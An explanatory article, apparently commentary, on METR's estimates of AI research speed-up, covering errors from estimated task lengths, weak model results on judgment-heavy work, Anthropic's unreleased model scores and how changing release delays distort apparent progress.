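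Adding longer tasks lets evaluators measure somewhat more capable models, but it introduces a different error. Paying people to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so evaluators increasingly have to estimate how long the work would take. If the estimates for the longest tasks are 50% too high, the measured time horizon of the best models is too. When the time horizon doubles every four months, that error adds more than two months of apparent progress.

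Results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right. If choosing what to study remains difficult for AI, progress on well-specified tasks could become twice as fast while the rest of research speeds up much less.

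### Models that outsiders can't see

Anthropic showed METR the scores of unreleased models, which researchers can't get from public benchmarks. METR also learned when most employees first got access to each model, which is a better date for detecting a research-labor loop than the public launch. METR didn't test these models itself and had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump at Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The newer internal models were too good to fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. However, dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased entries are versions of models that Anthropic did release, because they share dates with public models and differ from them by less than two points. Counting both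 versions as independent evidence would make the trend look more certain than it is.

Changes in the delay before release distort the pace of progress seen in public data. If every model comes out six months after staff start using it, the public trend is six months late but has the right slope. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the models from those 12 months of work come out over 15 months, and a real speed-up of 1.9 times looks like 1.5. If the delay shrinks from five months to two, the models from 12 months of work come out over nine, and steady progress looks 1.3 times as fast as it is.
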